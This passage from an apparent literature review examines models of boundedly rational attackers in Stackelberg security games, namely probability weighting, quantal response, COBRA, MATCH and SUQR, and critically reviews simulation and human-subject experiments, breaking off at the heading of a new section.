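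*Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) includes a weighting curve in its model of a criminal who moves around a city. At each location the criminal picks a direction, which usually takes him where he intended but sometimes to another neighbouring location. He looks only one step ahead and chooses each direction with a probability proportional to its perceived reward. The police decide how many patrol hours to give each location, and more hours reduce the criminal's reward there.

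The curved weighting complicates the computation much less here than in BRPT. It applies to the chance that a move leads to the intended place, which the police can't change, so each weight is a fixed number they can calculate beforehand. The non-convexity comes from two equations that the problem would contain even without misperception. One defines the choice probabilities as shares of the total perceived reward, and the other makes the patrol hours add up to the budget.

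Wu and colleagues write the problem as a signomial program. A monomial here is a positive constant times powers of positive variables, such as 3x²/y. A geometric program minimises a sum of monomials, keeps other such sums below a monomial, and has equations only between single monomials. Taking logarithms makes it convex. The two troublesome equations contain sums, so the problem is not a geometric program. The algorithm starts from a trial allocation and replaces each of those sums with the single monomial that best approximates it near that allocation. It then solves the resulting geometric program and repeats from the new allocation until the improvement is negligible. This finds a local optimum, so a better allocation may exist elsewhere.

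Wu and colleagues tried the algorithm on 35 intersections in San Francisco, using four weeks of crime records from October 2018 and a budget of 400 patrol hours. The police wanted to keep the criminal's total reward over 20 steps low and his chance of reaching any of three sensitive intersections below 0.3. The algorithm converged after 32 rounds, in just under four minutes, on an allocation that put that chance at 0.19. They do not compare the result with an allocation designed for a criminal who perceives the probabilities correctly, so the example shows that the method runs but not that modelling the curved weighting helps.

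### Hardness from risk aversion

Sinha's 2026 paper on convex risk measures contains a stronger hardness result than any of these, and it holds for followers who choose without noise. He proved that, for some fixed margin of error, finding a commitment within that margin of the best is NP-hard. His followers, like those in prospect theory, give extra weight to some probabilities, but the non-linearity is in a different place, so the result does not carry over directly to prospect theory.

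Sinha's players average linearly over mixed strategies, then give extra weight to states of the environment with low payoffs. If there is only one possible state, the risk measure has no effect, and the game reduces to a standard one that linear programs solve quickly. Probability weighting instead acts on the defender's own randomisation, so it matters even when nothing else is uncertain.

The follower also behaves differently. A risk-averse follower may strictly prefer a mixture of actions to any single one, because mixing hedges against the environment, whereas an attacker who maximises prospect over a list of targets picks one. Sinha's proof depends on this hedging. It starts from the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, which is known to be hard. The leader's probabilities describe the division, and the follower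 spreads his response over actions that correspond to the links. The leader does better when the division cuts more links. The construction also needs one state of the environment for each of the follower's actions, so the number of states grows with the network.

The theorem therefore doesn't affect the bisection argument, and it doesn't show how hard the problem is in general matrix games with curved weighting. Even for Sinha's games, the proof establishes hardness only at a precision of about 1/40,000 of the payoff range, so a fast algorithm accurate to within one per cent of that range could still exist.

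## Simulations with attackers whose distortion is unknown

To use the methods in the last two sections, the defender must know what each target is worth to the attacker, which distortion he applies and how strong it is. A real defender is more likely to have only a record of past commitments and the attacks that followed. Researchers have tried to find good commitments from such records alone, and have tested their methods on simulated attackers.

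### Five targets, four attackers

*Duel-based neuroevolutionary method for Stackelberg Security Games with boundedly rational Attacker* (Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2023) uses a small game to show why the model of the attacker matters. Two guards protect five targets, and the defender gets 0 for catching the attacker. The coverage stays the same, and only how the attacker chooses a target changes.

| Target | Coverage | Defender's payoff if the attack succeeds | Defender's expected payoff if attacked | Chosen by | Chance of a quantal attack |
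|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.15 | | 18% |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.36 | Flattening attacker | 20% |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.72 | Prospect-theory attacker | 20.5% |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.30 | | 20.5% |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.24 | Rational attacker | 21% |

The flattening attacker has δ = 0.5 (earlier sections call this parameter α). To him, the difference in coverage between targets 2 and 5 looks half its true size, and he switches to target 2. The prospect-theory attacker, with γ = 0.64 and losses counting 2.25 times as much as gains, attacks target 3, and the defender loses three times as much as against the rational attacker. Loss aversion probably contributes to his choice, since target 3 has the least coverage. The quantal attacker, with λ = 0.8, spreads his attacks, and the defender loses 0.36 on average.

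This quantal attacker chooses almost at random. His λ is close to the 0.76 that Yang and colleagues estimated, but the payoffs here are about a tenth the size of those used for that estimate, which makes his choices much noisier. The scale of the payoffs does not affect the choices of the other three attackers.

### What past attacks can reveal

Suppose the defender sees an attack on target 2 but doesn't know the attacker's payoffs. The attacker may perceive the coverage probabilities as closer together than they are. But a rational attacker whose payoff for success at target 2 was 0.25 higher would also attack it, because the expected utilities of targets 2 to 5, inferred from the quantal probabilities, are within 0.1 of one another.

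In a single-step game, more data would not help the defender tell an attacker who flattens probabilities from a rational attacker with different payoffs. As shown earlier, the two behave identically whatever the commitment. Loss aversion is just as hard to detect, because it only replaces the payoffs with other fixed numbers. Mistaking one of these attackers for another does not hurt the defender, since they make the same choices and call for the same commitment.

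An attacker's choices can reveal a curved weighting function. As the two-target game showed, an inverse-S attacker can choose target 2 at two commitments but target 1 halfway between them, which a rational attacker would never do, whatever his payoffs. If the attacker always chooses what looks best to him, three such attacks would be enough to rule out accurate perception and flattening. If he chooses noisily, the defender needs to observe many attacks at each commitment.

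### Replacing the attacker's model with a network

In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) train a neural network to predict how well a defender's commitment will do, then search for the commitment with the best prediction. They don't try to identify the attacker's distortion.

The simulations model deep packet inspection, in which a detection system examines the traffic to some of the computers on a network. Inspection slows the traffic, so the system checks one group of computers for a fixed period, which is one step of the game, and then moves to another group. The attacker picks one computer and is caught if the system inspects it in any step.

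The network estimates the defender's expected payoff from the coverage of every computer at every step. For each game, Żychowski and Mańdziuk train it on 5,000 random mixed strategies, each combining at most five pure strategies. They label each mixed strategy with the defender's exact payoff against a simulated attacker who follows flattening, prospect theory or quantal response. They give the network this payoff but not which model the attacker follows or what he values.

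The search uses the same kind of evolutionary method as the sequential flattening tests, but it uses the network instead of explicitly calculating the attacker's response. It starts with 100 random pure strategies and runs for 1,000 generations.

The main weakness is the network's prediction error, which for a prospect-theory attacker in one-step games rises from an average of 0.010 with four computers to 0.232 with 128. In some large games, the error exceeds the difference between the best and worst commitments.

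The 2023 version therefore compares strategies instead of scoring them. Its network takes the coverages of two strategies and predicts which is better for the defender. Comparing strategies is easier than scoring them, and the evolutionary algorithm requires only a ranking. Mańdziuk and Żychowski generate 1,000 random strategies, a fifth as many as before, and train the network on 50,000 pairs drawn from them. To build each new generation, the algorithm repeatedly picks two strategies at random and keeps the predicted winner. It also goes through the whole pool to find the two strategies that appear best and keeps them automatically.

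### Results on 90 games

The simulations ran both versions on the same 90 games, which had 4 to 128 computers and one, two or four steps. Rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and penalties between −1 and 0. The table gives the defender's average payoff over all 90 games. The last column is a benchmark in which the evolutionary search calculates the attacker's response from his true model and payoffs.

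| Simulated attacker | Exact plan for a rational attacker | 2021 method | 2023 method | Evolution with the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening (δ = 0.5) | −0.490 | −0.473 | −0.471 | −0.471 |
| Prospect theory (γ = 0.64) | −0.492 | −0.459 | −0.458 | −0.457 |
| Quantal response (λ = 0.8) | −0.492 | −0.461 | −0.460 | −0.459 |

The 2021 method achieves 89% to 94% of the improvement possible with the true model, and the 2023 method achieves 97% to 99%. This difference is statistically significant but tiny, so the 2023 method's main advantage is that it needs less data. Allowing for the distortion tends to help more in larger games. Against the prospect-theory attacker in one-step games, the 2023 method improves on the rational plan by 0.002 with four computers and by 0.116 with 128.

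These payoffs are surprisingly good given how weak the networks are in large games. With 128 computers, one step and a prospect-theory attacker, the 2023 network picks the better of two random strategies only 63.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet the final commitment comes within 0.001 of the benchmark. Small advantages can accumulate over 1,000 generations, and the mistakes may mostly involve pairs of strategies that are almost equally good.

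Mańdziuk and Żychowski suggest that prospect theory is the hardest model to learn because it changes both probabilities and payoffs. A more specific explanation may be that only the curved weighting gives the network a different kind of problem from a rational attacker. Flattening is equivalent to a change of payoffs, and the network is never given the payoffs, so flattening attackers should be about as hard to learn as rational ones. In one-step games with 128 computers, the network's accuracy is 69.9% for flattening attackers and 70.2% for rational ones.

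The results for several steps depend on a formula that is correct only if the steps are independent. Both papers calculate the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances that the system misses the computer at each step. Suppose an attack takes two steps, and the system inspects the computer in both steps half the time and in neither step the other half. The attack then succeeds half the time, but the formula gives a quarter.

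The training data are also much better than a real defender's records. To collect such data, a defender would have to use 1,000 different random strategies, each for long enough that the attacker could learn it. At one month per strategy, that would take 83 years. The labels are easier to obtain if the attacker always responds to a commitment in the same way, because the defender can see from a single attack which target he prefers and calculate the expected payoff. The defender learns much less from a single attack by a quantal attacker.

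The simulations mainly show that the methods can recover behaviour that the researchers built into the attacker. They are not evidence that people behave that way, and a simulated attacker with an S-shaped curve might have given equally good results. Żychowski and Mańdziuk expect their method to have a significant advantage over a fixed model when the real attacker fits none of the three models. That is plausible, but they trained and tested each network on the same kind of attacker, so the experiments do not test it.

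### The comparison of running times

Mańdziuk and Żychowski report that their evolutionary method is two orders of magnitude faster than the leading mixed-integer linear program (MILP). They measure its running time both with and without network training, which a defender can do in advance. But the two methods solve different problems, since the MILP finds the exact commitment against a rational attacker with known payoffs, while the evolutionary method finds an approximate commitment against an attacker described only by the training data.

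They did not time a MILP that included the distortions because, they said, these would make the constraints nonlinear. That claim is too strong for one-step games. Flattening keeps the constraints linear, and BRPT approximates prospect theory with straight segments. The bisection method described earlier would also work for one-step games if the defender knew the attacker's curve and payoffs. For a game with 128 computers, it would need about 6.5 million evaluations of the prospect formula, which takes little computation. The learned method's main advantage in one-step games is that it doesn't need a model of the attacker, rather than its speed.

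### Learning payoffs from choices

Other work asks what a leader can learn about a follower's payoffs. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) shows that noise can help. A rational attacker who always hits target 5 reveals only that he likes it best. A quantal attacker also reveals by how much, because the formula for his choices gives

U_i − U_j = ln(q_i/q_j)/λ.

In the five-target game, attack rates of 21% and 20% imply that target 5 is worth about 0.06 more to the attacker than target 2. The defender has to estimate those rates, and would need to observe about 16,000 attacks to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. The defender must also know λ, because the attack rates alone determine only λ times the difference in value.

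A leader can learn the follower's unknown parameters faster by choosing informative commitments. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the follower's choices depend on these parameters. After each round, their algorithm updates its estimate and picks the action expected to be most informative. A second algorithm also accounts for the leader's losses and gives less weight to learning as the rounds pass.

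Both algorithms were tested on one simulated game with three unknown parameters. After 20 rounds, their parameter estimates varied less than when the leader acted at random. The second algorithm approached the equilibrium faster than a leader who only minimised expected cost, but this difference disappeared over 100 rounds. The leader in this model commits to a definite action, so the follower has no probabilities to distort. The proofs also assume that different parameters always produce different behaviour. This assumption would fail for an attacker whose payoffs and degree of probability flattening are both unknown, because several combinations of the two produce the same choices.

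Learning is much harder when the attacks come from several types of attacker. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* assumes that each follower responds perfectly and that the leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common the types are. It measures regret, the total payoff the leader loses by not always using the best commitment. If the leader sees only the followers' actions, regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits in the payoffs. With 32-bit payoffs, it can reach the order of 2^64. In the games behind this result, only a tiny region of commitments earns the leader anything, and every commitment outside it produces the same responses, so those responses don't help the leader locate the region.

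If the leader also learns each follower's type after the attack, one algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Since the algorithm works for any payoffs, it also covers followers who each flatten the leader's probabilities by a fixed amount. It does not cover curved weighting, because it requires the regions where each response is best to have flat sides.

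*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses curved weighting, though not in a security game. In its model, a leader publishes a rule, such as one for approving loans, and applicants alter their details to satisfy it. Loss-averse applicants may not make changes that would benefit them, which makes a rule designed for rational applicants too strict. Applicants who overrate their chances may change more than expected, which makes the rule too lenient. These applicants misjudge the chance of acceptance, whereas an attacker in a security game misjudges the defender's randomisation.

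### Insurance against the wrong model

A defender with too little data to learn from can choose a commitment that works reasonably well against many attackers. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning for a quantal attacker even when the defender doubts that the attacker is quantal. In the paper's game, the defender hides a decoy at one node of a computer network and the attacker picks a node. The paper compares the quantal plan with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium on networks of 8 and 16 nodes, using two ways of scoring real software vulnerabilities.

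The first simulations allow the defender to assume the wrong λ. Across 144 combinations of assumed and true values, the quantal plan always did better than the equilibrium plan. In one 16-node game, the equilibrium plan makes five nodes equally attractive to the attacker, and its predicted payoff of −76.9 depends on him choosing the one the defender prefers. A quantal attacker divides his attacks evenly among the five, so the defender gets about −77.4. With the other scoring system, nine nodes tie and the shortfall is about 17. This fits the theorem of Bulinski and colleagues that mixed equilibrium commitments almost always depend on a tie that can break against the leader, here the defender.

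The benefit varies greatly. In the first of those games, the quantal plan gains 0.19 on average, or about 0.25% of the loss. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 other settings, but they rebuilt and rescaled the payoffs for each setting, so these percentages are weak evidence about the main games.

They then tested a quantal plan with λ = 2 against 18 attackers, including some who did not follow quantal response. It beat the equilibrium plan against 12, roughly tied against two and lost narrowly against four. One of those four attacks as if the decoy were equally likely to be at every node, which amounts to completely flattening the probabilities. This is the only test with distorted probabilities. A defender who knew about the distortion could always catch this attacker by putting the decoy at his favourite node every time, so using the quantal plan as insurance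 is a poor substitute here for knowing the attacker's model.

The methods for security games and other leader-follower games cover different kinds of uncertainty.

| Work | Follower's payoffs | Noisy choice | Distorted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żychowski and Mańdziuk; Mańdziuk and Żychowski | Unknown | In the quantal tests | In the flattening and prospect-theory tests |
| *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* | Unknown | Yes | No |
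| Chen and colleagues | Partly unknown | Yes, with known λ | No |
| *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* | Unknown | No | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | Known | Yes | Complete flattening, in one test |

In the two-target game, planning for a noisy attacker can fail if the attacker instead misperceives probabilities. Against an undistorted quantal attacker with λ = 0.76, the best coverage of target 1 is about 0.70, the same as the simple precaution suggested earlier. This coverage therefore does better than the plan for a rational attacker when the attacker is the flattening or inverse-S type, but worse when he is rational or S-shaped. Planning for noise happens to raise the coverage of target 1 in this game, which helps against an attacker who chooses without noise only if he understates differences in coverage.

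## Experiments with a single attack

To study how people attack, rather than simulated attackers, researchers have mostly used a short computer game. A player sees the rewards and penalties at eight doors, three of which have guards, and may get some information about how often each door is guarded. The player then opens one door. Researchers compare commitments by the defender's expected payoff at the doors people chose, so where the guards happened to stand doesn't affect the comparison.

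### COBRA's trials

Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on engineering students at the University of Southern California, who played thieves trying to steal treasure from pirates. The main experiment had 178 players and a follow-up had 40 more, for a total of 2,960 games. Each player started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point.

The experiments used four games with different payoffs. Pita and colleagues designed games 1 to 3 so that a small mistake by the attacker could cost the defender a lot. COBRA guards against this danger, so these games were likely to favour it. Game 4 was zero-sum. Before choosing, players saw no patrols, five patrols, 20 patrols or the exact coverage of every door. Each result is based on 40 players' choices.

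All versions of COBRA used a tolerance of ε = 2.5. One had no flattening, another adjusted α to what the players had seen, and a third always used the α for five patrols. The experiments compared them with other strategies, including maximin and the plan for a rational attacker. The table gives the main statistically significant results.

| Players saw | Games 1 and 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 (zero-sum) |
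|---|---|---|---|
| No patrols | Adjusted α beat the rational plan | Adjusted α beat the rational plan | No significant difference |
| Five patrols | Fixed α beat all other plans | No significant difference | Fixed α beat all other plans |
| 20 patrols | Fixed α beat all other plans | No significant difference | Fixed α brought no benefit |
| Exact coverage | Fixed α beat all other plans | Rational plan beat all other plans | Fixed α brought no benefit |

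The gains could be large. In game 1 with exact coverage, the defender averaged −0.33 with fixed α and −2.19 with the rational plan.

### Flattening or tolerance?

Flattening clearly helped when players had seen nothing. In game 2, the defender averaged −1.46 with α = 0 and 0.70 with α = 1. The tolerance and the players' choices were the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from flattening. But these players had no probabilities to distort, and someone who knows nothing about the guards can reasonably treat the doors as equally likely to have one. The result therefore shows the value of exploiting ignorance.

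When players knew the exact coverage, the adjusted version had α = 0, so any gain over the rational plan came from the tolerance. In the published figures for game 1, 28 of the 40 players who faced this version chose doors that gave the defender −0.36. Even if the other 12 had all chosen the worst door, at −4.58, the average would have been −1.63. The tolerance therefore accounts for at least 30% of the improvement from −2.19 to −0.33, and could account for nearly all of it.

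The rest came from the fixed version's α of 0.37, but that doesn't prove that players treated the probabilities on the screen as more even than they were. The two commitments differ by no more than 0.07 at any door. The main change moves coverage from doors 1 and 6, which offer the attacker a reward of 1, to doors 4 and 8, which offer 6 and 3. That could also help against players who read the coverage correctly but choose imprecisely. Pita and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people find it harder to compare doors when coverage is spread evenly, and a higher α makes the coverage less even.

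Game 4 is a better test because it is zero-sum, so the tolerance has no effect unless the plan also assumes flattening. With α fixed at 0.75, COBRA beat every other plan when players had seen five patrols, but not when they had seen 20 or knew the exact coverage. This suggests that people judge the odds to be closer to equal than they are when they have little information, and that strong flattening disappears as they learn more. The results don't rule out mild flattening, because COBRA produces the same commitment in this game for every α up to 0.5.

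Pita and colleagues never tested flattening without the tolerance on people, so the trials can't show what flattening achieves by itself.

*Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games* (Pita, Yang and colleagues, 2011) later modelled an attacker who flattens the coverage and then chooses noisily, by quantal response. Players saw five patrols. The choices of 33 people gave an estimate of α = 0.55, and another 37 people then played against new commitments. These included seven plans with flattening, each using a different α, and one plan without it. The best of the seven did better than the plan without flattening for all four sets of payoffs, but none of the differences was significant, and choosing the best of seven favoured flattening.

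In practice, flattening is hard to separate from noise. The best estimate of λ was 0.12 without flattening and 0.25 with α = 0.5, so the product λ(1 − α) was almost the same in both cases, at 0.12 and 0.125.

Using the wrong λ also hurt the defender. With λ = 0.12 and no flattening, the plan gave one gate coverage of only 0.15, although that gate offered the attacker a reward of 9. Half of the 18 players attacked it, and the defender lost 2.24 per attack. With λ = 0.76, the plan would have given that gate coverage of 0.44.

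### Prospect theory against quantal response

*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) first tested plans based on prospect theory and quantal response against human players. Yang and colleagues (2013) expanded that experiment and added prospect-theory parameters fitted to security games. Players always saw the exact probability that each of the eight gates was guarded, so they did not have to guess it.

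Yang and colleagues wanted payoffs from more than one kind of game, so they generated 1,000 random sets, sorted them into four groups by features such as the ratio of the attacker's rewards to his penalties, and took a typical set from each group. They considered only sets for which the models recommended clearly different commitments. They also used the payoffs from COBRA's games 1 to 3, which all fell into the same group, so COBRA's earlier trials had covered only a narrow part of the range of games.

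Yang and colleagues fitted the parameters to the choices of 80 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played 35 games, which combined the seven sets of payoffs with five commitments. Different people then played 70 test games, with ten commitments for each set of payoffs. Each test player played 40 games and learned the results only at the end. They received 50 cents plus one cent per point, and the average bonus was $1.45. Yang and colleagues report that 80 to 91 people played each game, but the percentages they list for payoff set 6 are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that only 60 people played those games.

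The plans based on prospect theory used two groups of parameters.

| Parameter | From the literature | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the weighting function, γ | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Exponent for gains | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Exponent for losses | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| Loss aversion, θ | 2.25 | 2.2 |

The two models have similar values of γ and θ but weight losses very differently. With the parameters from the literature, losing 10 points hurts 2.25 times as much as winning 10 pleases. With the fitted parameters, it hurts only 0.88 times as much, and losses outweigh equal gains only up to about seven points.

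Yang and colleagues fitted these parameters by trying about 320,000 combinations and keeping the one that correctly predicted the most choices. The fitted model predicted 26% of the choices used for the fit, compared with 25% for the parameters from the literature. The rational model, which is prospect theory with all four parameters equal to 1, predicted 27%, but the search excluded it by requiring γ to be below 1.

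In the test games, BRPT is designed for an attacker who always picks the gate with the highest prospect, while RPT adds a tolerance of 2.5. The quantal-response plans come from BRQR, with λ set to 0.76 or 0.55, and from a version that adds a bonus for the least-covered gate. The next table shows the defender's average payoff for six of the ten commitments. These averages are calculated from the payoffs, coverage and choices that Yang and colleagues list. In the table, BRPT and RPT use the parameters from the literature, and the quantal plan uses λ = 0.76.

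| Payoff set | Rational | BRPT | COBRA | RPT | Quantal | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.59 | −0.76 | −0.38 | −0.20 | 0.21 | −0.55 |
| 2 | −0.15 | −0.85 | 0.13 | −0.16 | 1.27 | −0.19 |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.83 | 0.05 | −0.37 | 0.05 | −1.18 |
| 4 | −2.06 | −1.89 | −1.13 | −0.35 | −0.13 | −1.21 |
| 5 | −1.32 | −2.05 | −0.79 | −0.73 | −0.62 | −1.31 |
| 6 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −1.11 | −1.08 | −0.68 | −1.36 |
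| 7 | −1.85 | −1.89 | −1.25 | −1.35 | −1.04 | −1.77 |
| Average | −1.23 | −1.32 | −0.64 | −0.61 | −0.14 | −1.08 |

BRPT with parameters from the literature did significantly worse than all three quantal-response plans on every set of payoffs, although one of these 21 comparisons was significant only at the 10% level. RPT with the same parameters did better, and on payoff sets 3, 4 and 5 it did not differ significantly from any quantal-response plan. Fitting the parameters made little difference to the defender, who averaged −1.21 with the fitted BRPT and −0.67 with the fitted RPT.

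On average, allowing for mistakes seems to matter much more than using prospect theory. Adding a tolerance improves the defender's result by 0.59 from the rational plan to COBRA, and by 0.71 from BRPT to RPT. Replacing expected utility with prospects changes the result by less than 0.1, whether or not the plan has a tolerance. The comparison is slightly imperfect because COBRA also assumed some flattening, with α between 0 and 0.37.

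Payoff sets 5, 6 and 7 are the same as those in games 1, 2 and 3 of COBRA's trials, so the results can be compared. When students knew the exact coverage, COBRA did better than the rational plan in games 1 and 2 but worse in game 3. With the online players, COBRA did better on the payoffs from games 1 and 3 and slightly worse on those from game 2. The ranking seems to depend on who plays, so a result from one small group on one set of payoffs is weak evidence.

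### What the models predicted

Yang and colleagues also measured how often players chose a gate other than the one each model predicted as most likely. In the test games, this error rate was 71% for prospect theory with either group of parameters, and 67% for both the rational model and quantal response. These last two must be equal, because the most likely choice under quantal response is always the gate with the highest expected utility. Adding the bonus for the least-covered gate reduced the error rate to 65%. Random guessing among eight gates would have an error rate of 87.5%.

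Quantal response did much better when Yang and colleagues compared the whole distribution of players' choices with each model's prediction. On their measure of distance, where zero is a perfect match, it scored 0.22 or 0.23, compared with 0.76 for the rational model and 0.81 for prospect theory. But this measure penalises any model that predicts every player will choose the same gate. Prospect theory would have scored better with the same weighting curve if it had allowed for noise.

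The experiment's main limit is that Yang and colleagues did not test quantal response applied to prospects. They tested prospect theory without random choice, and quantal response without probability weighting or loss aversion. RPT's tolerance is only a partial substitute for the combination, because it doesn't predict how often players will choose each gate. BRPT's poor results therefore show that people don't reliably pick the gate with the highest prospect, but not that they perceive probabilities accurately.

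Payoff set 4 shows why the missing combination matters. The rational plan gives all eight gates nearly the same expected utility, between 1.42 and 1.52, so quantal response with λ = 0.76 predicts that each gate will attract 12% or 13% of attacks. The attacks in the experiment were distributed as follows:

| Gate | Coverage | Attacker's reward | Attacker's penalty | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
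| 1 | 0.22 | 3 | −4 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 7 | −8 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 3 | −5 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 9 | −8 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2 | −9 | 22% |
| 6 | 0.58 | 9 | −4 | 21% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 7 | −1 | 23% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 8 | −6 | 3% |

The players' choices are far too uneven to be chance, so noise around expected utility can't explain them. Prospect theory with parameters from the literature predicts that every player will attack gate 7. That was the most popular gate, but 77% of players attacked other gates. A model that combined prospect theory with noise might have predicted the choices better than either one, though this game alone couldn't show whether any improvement came from the probability weighting curve or from loss aversion.

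### The pull of an unguarded gate

Many players chose gates with very little coverage, even when the reward was poor. Yang and colleagues studied this with four new sets of payoffs and another 80 players. They compared ordinary BRQR with the version that assumes attackers favour the least-covered gate.

In one of these games, BRQR with λ = 0.76 left gate 3 with coverage of 0.05. Gate 3 offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of −6, for an expected utility of 0.65, compared with 5.08 for gate 4. Gate 4 drew 58% of attacks, but gate 3 drew the next largest share, 16%. An inverse-S curve makes the attacks on gate 3 harder to explain, because it exaggerates the 5% chance of being caught. Underweighting that chance doesn't explain them either, since even a player who ignored it completely would value gate 3 at only 1.

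With two of the four sets of payoffs, an attack on the gate that BRQR covered least carried a large penalty for the defender. In those games, the version with the bonus did significantly better, and nobody chose that gate once it had more coverage. With the other two sets, attacks on the least-covered gate did the defender little harm, and the plans performed about equally well.

### Planning without a model of the attacker

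If none of these models describes people well, a defender might do better without one. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed MATCH, which limits the damage from any mistake the attacker might make. Let a be the attacker's expected utility at his best target and d the defender's payoff if he attacks it. For every other target j, unless it is always guarded, MATCH requires

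d − U_j^d(x_j) ≤ β(a − U_j^a(x_j)).

With β = 1, MATCH ensures that the defender never loses more from the attacker's mistake than the attacker does. With β = 0, it offers the same guarantee as maximin, and with a very large β it gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the two-target game used earlier, setting β = 1 gives a coverage of 0.652 on target 1, about halfway between the maximin commitment of 0.636 and the rational commitment of 0.667.

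The programme that computes MATCH is linear apart from the attacker's choice of target, and it runs far faster than BRQR. MATCH also avoids COBRA's sharp cut-off at ε, because the damage it permits to the defender grows gradually with the size of the attacker's mistake.

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against BRQR with 363 people playing 8,823 games. They used four sets of payoffs from Yang and colleagues and 100 new ones, chosen so that the MATCH and BRQR plans ranged from almost identical to very different. On the new sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42 cases and BRQR in six, with no significant difference in the other 52. On the four older sets, MATCH did better on two, and the results for the other two were inconclusive.

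A statistical test rejected quantal response's predicted distribution of choices for 83 of the 100 new sets of payoffs. To check whether a bad value of λ caused this, Pita and colleagues re-estimated it for 15 sets on which MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that a single λ can't describe attackers across different games. When 41 people played again, with BRQR using a separate λ for each set, MATCH still did significantly better on eight of the 15 sets, and BRQR won none. Because MATCH had already won on all 15, these results don't show how the two would compare in general.

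### A model without expected utility

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, introduced SUQR, the model of noisy choice that replaces expected utility with a weighted sum of a target's features. They estimated the weights from only ten games with 33 players:

Û_i = −9.85x_i + 0.37R_i^a + 0.15P_i^a.

An extra 0.1 of coverage therefore reduces a target's appeal as much as cutting its reward by about 2.7 points. This helps to explain the attacks on gate 3, which was nearly unguarded. Quantal response with λ = 0.76 predicts that gate 3 will attract 3% as many attacks as gate 4, and SUQR predicts 68%, while the actual figure was 29%. SUQR's prediction is too high by a factor of about 2.3, which is a smaller proportional error than that of quantal response, whose prediction is too low by a factor of about 10.

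Nguyen and colleagues then tested SUQR on the 100 sets of payoffs from the MATCH study. Its predictions were statistically consistent with the players' choices for 51% of the sets, compared with 8% for quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty as features reduced SUQR's figure to 44%.

The study mainly compared MATCH with SU-BRQR, which plans for a SUQR attacker. The whole study involved 547 people and 11,102 games. Each experiment used 22 sets of payoffs. The table counts only significant wins.

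| Players and game | SU-BRQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Some of SU-BRQR's advantage came from information that MATCH did not use. Nguyen and colleagues changed MATCH to measure the attacker's mistakes by SUQR's scores, and they also tuned its parameter β. With these changes, SU-BRQR's record against MATCH in the eight-target game fell from 13 wins and one loss to five wins and three losses. Nguyen and colleagues still preferred SU-BRQR, partly because tuning β requires solving MATCH many times.

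The experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, and 27 of them played each game. They chose more accurately than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but were still far from perfectly rational. SU-BRQR did better than the rational plan on all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly better on 19, even though its weights came from other people. Its lead over MATCH was smaller among the experts, perhaps partly because of those weights, but having fewer players also made significant differences harder to find.

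The 24-target game had nine guards, so average coverage was the same as before. Re-estimating the weights from 388 choices in that game gave −15.29 for coverage, 0.53 for reward and 0.34 for penalty. The improvement from eight wins to 11 suggests that a defender gains from fitting the model to the size of the game.

None of the estimates shows strong loss aversion. At the average coverage of 3/8, an attacker who computes expected utility should give a point of penalty 0.6 times as much weight as a point of reward. If losses counted 2.25 times as much as gains, the ratio would be about 1.35. The estimated ratio was 0.41 for the online workers in the eight-target game, 0.65 for the experts and 0.64 in the 24-target game. The comparison is rough because SUQR gives a penalty the same weight whatever the chance of suffering it.

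Researchers also can't tell from SUQR whether players flatten probabilities. Flattening multiplies every difference in coverage by 1 − α, so it only makes the estimated weight on coverage smaller. It also adds the same amount to every target's score, which doesn't affect the choice. Researchers could detect a curved weighting function from the choices, but Nguyen and colleagues used a straight line throughout and did not test for a curve.

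## Experiments that measured the shape of the weighting curve

The one-shot experiments did not test whether attackers have an S-shaped curve, since Yang and colleagues considered only values of γ below 1 and Nguyen and colleagues considered only a straight line. Two experiments published in 2015 used the Gonzalez-Wu function and allowed γ to be above or below 1. In both, the preferred model had a γ well above 1. Attackers seemed to underweight low coverage and overweight high coverage, the opposite of what prospect theory describes.

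### A poaching game over five rounds

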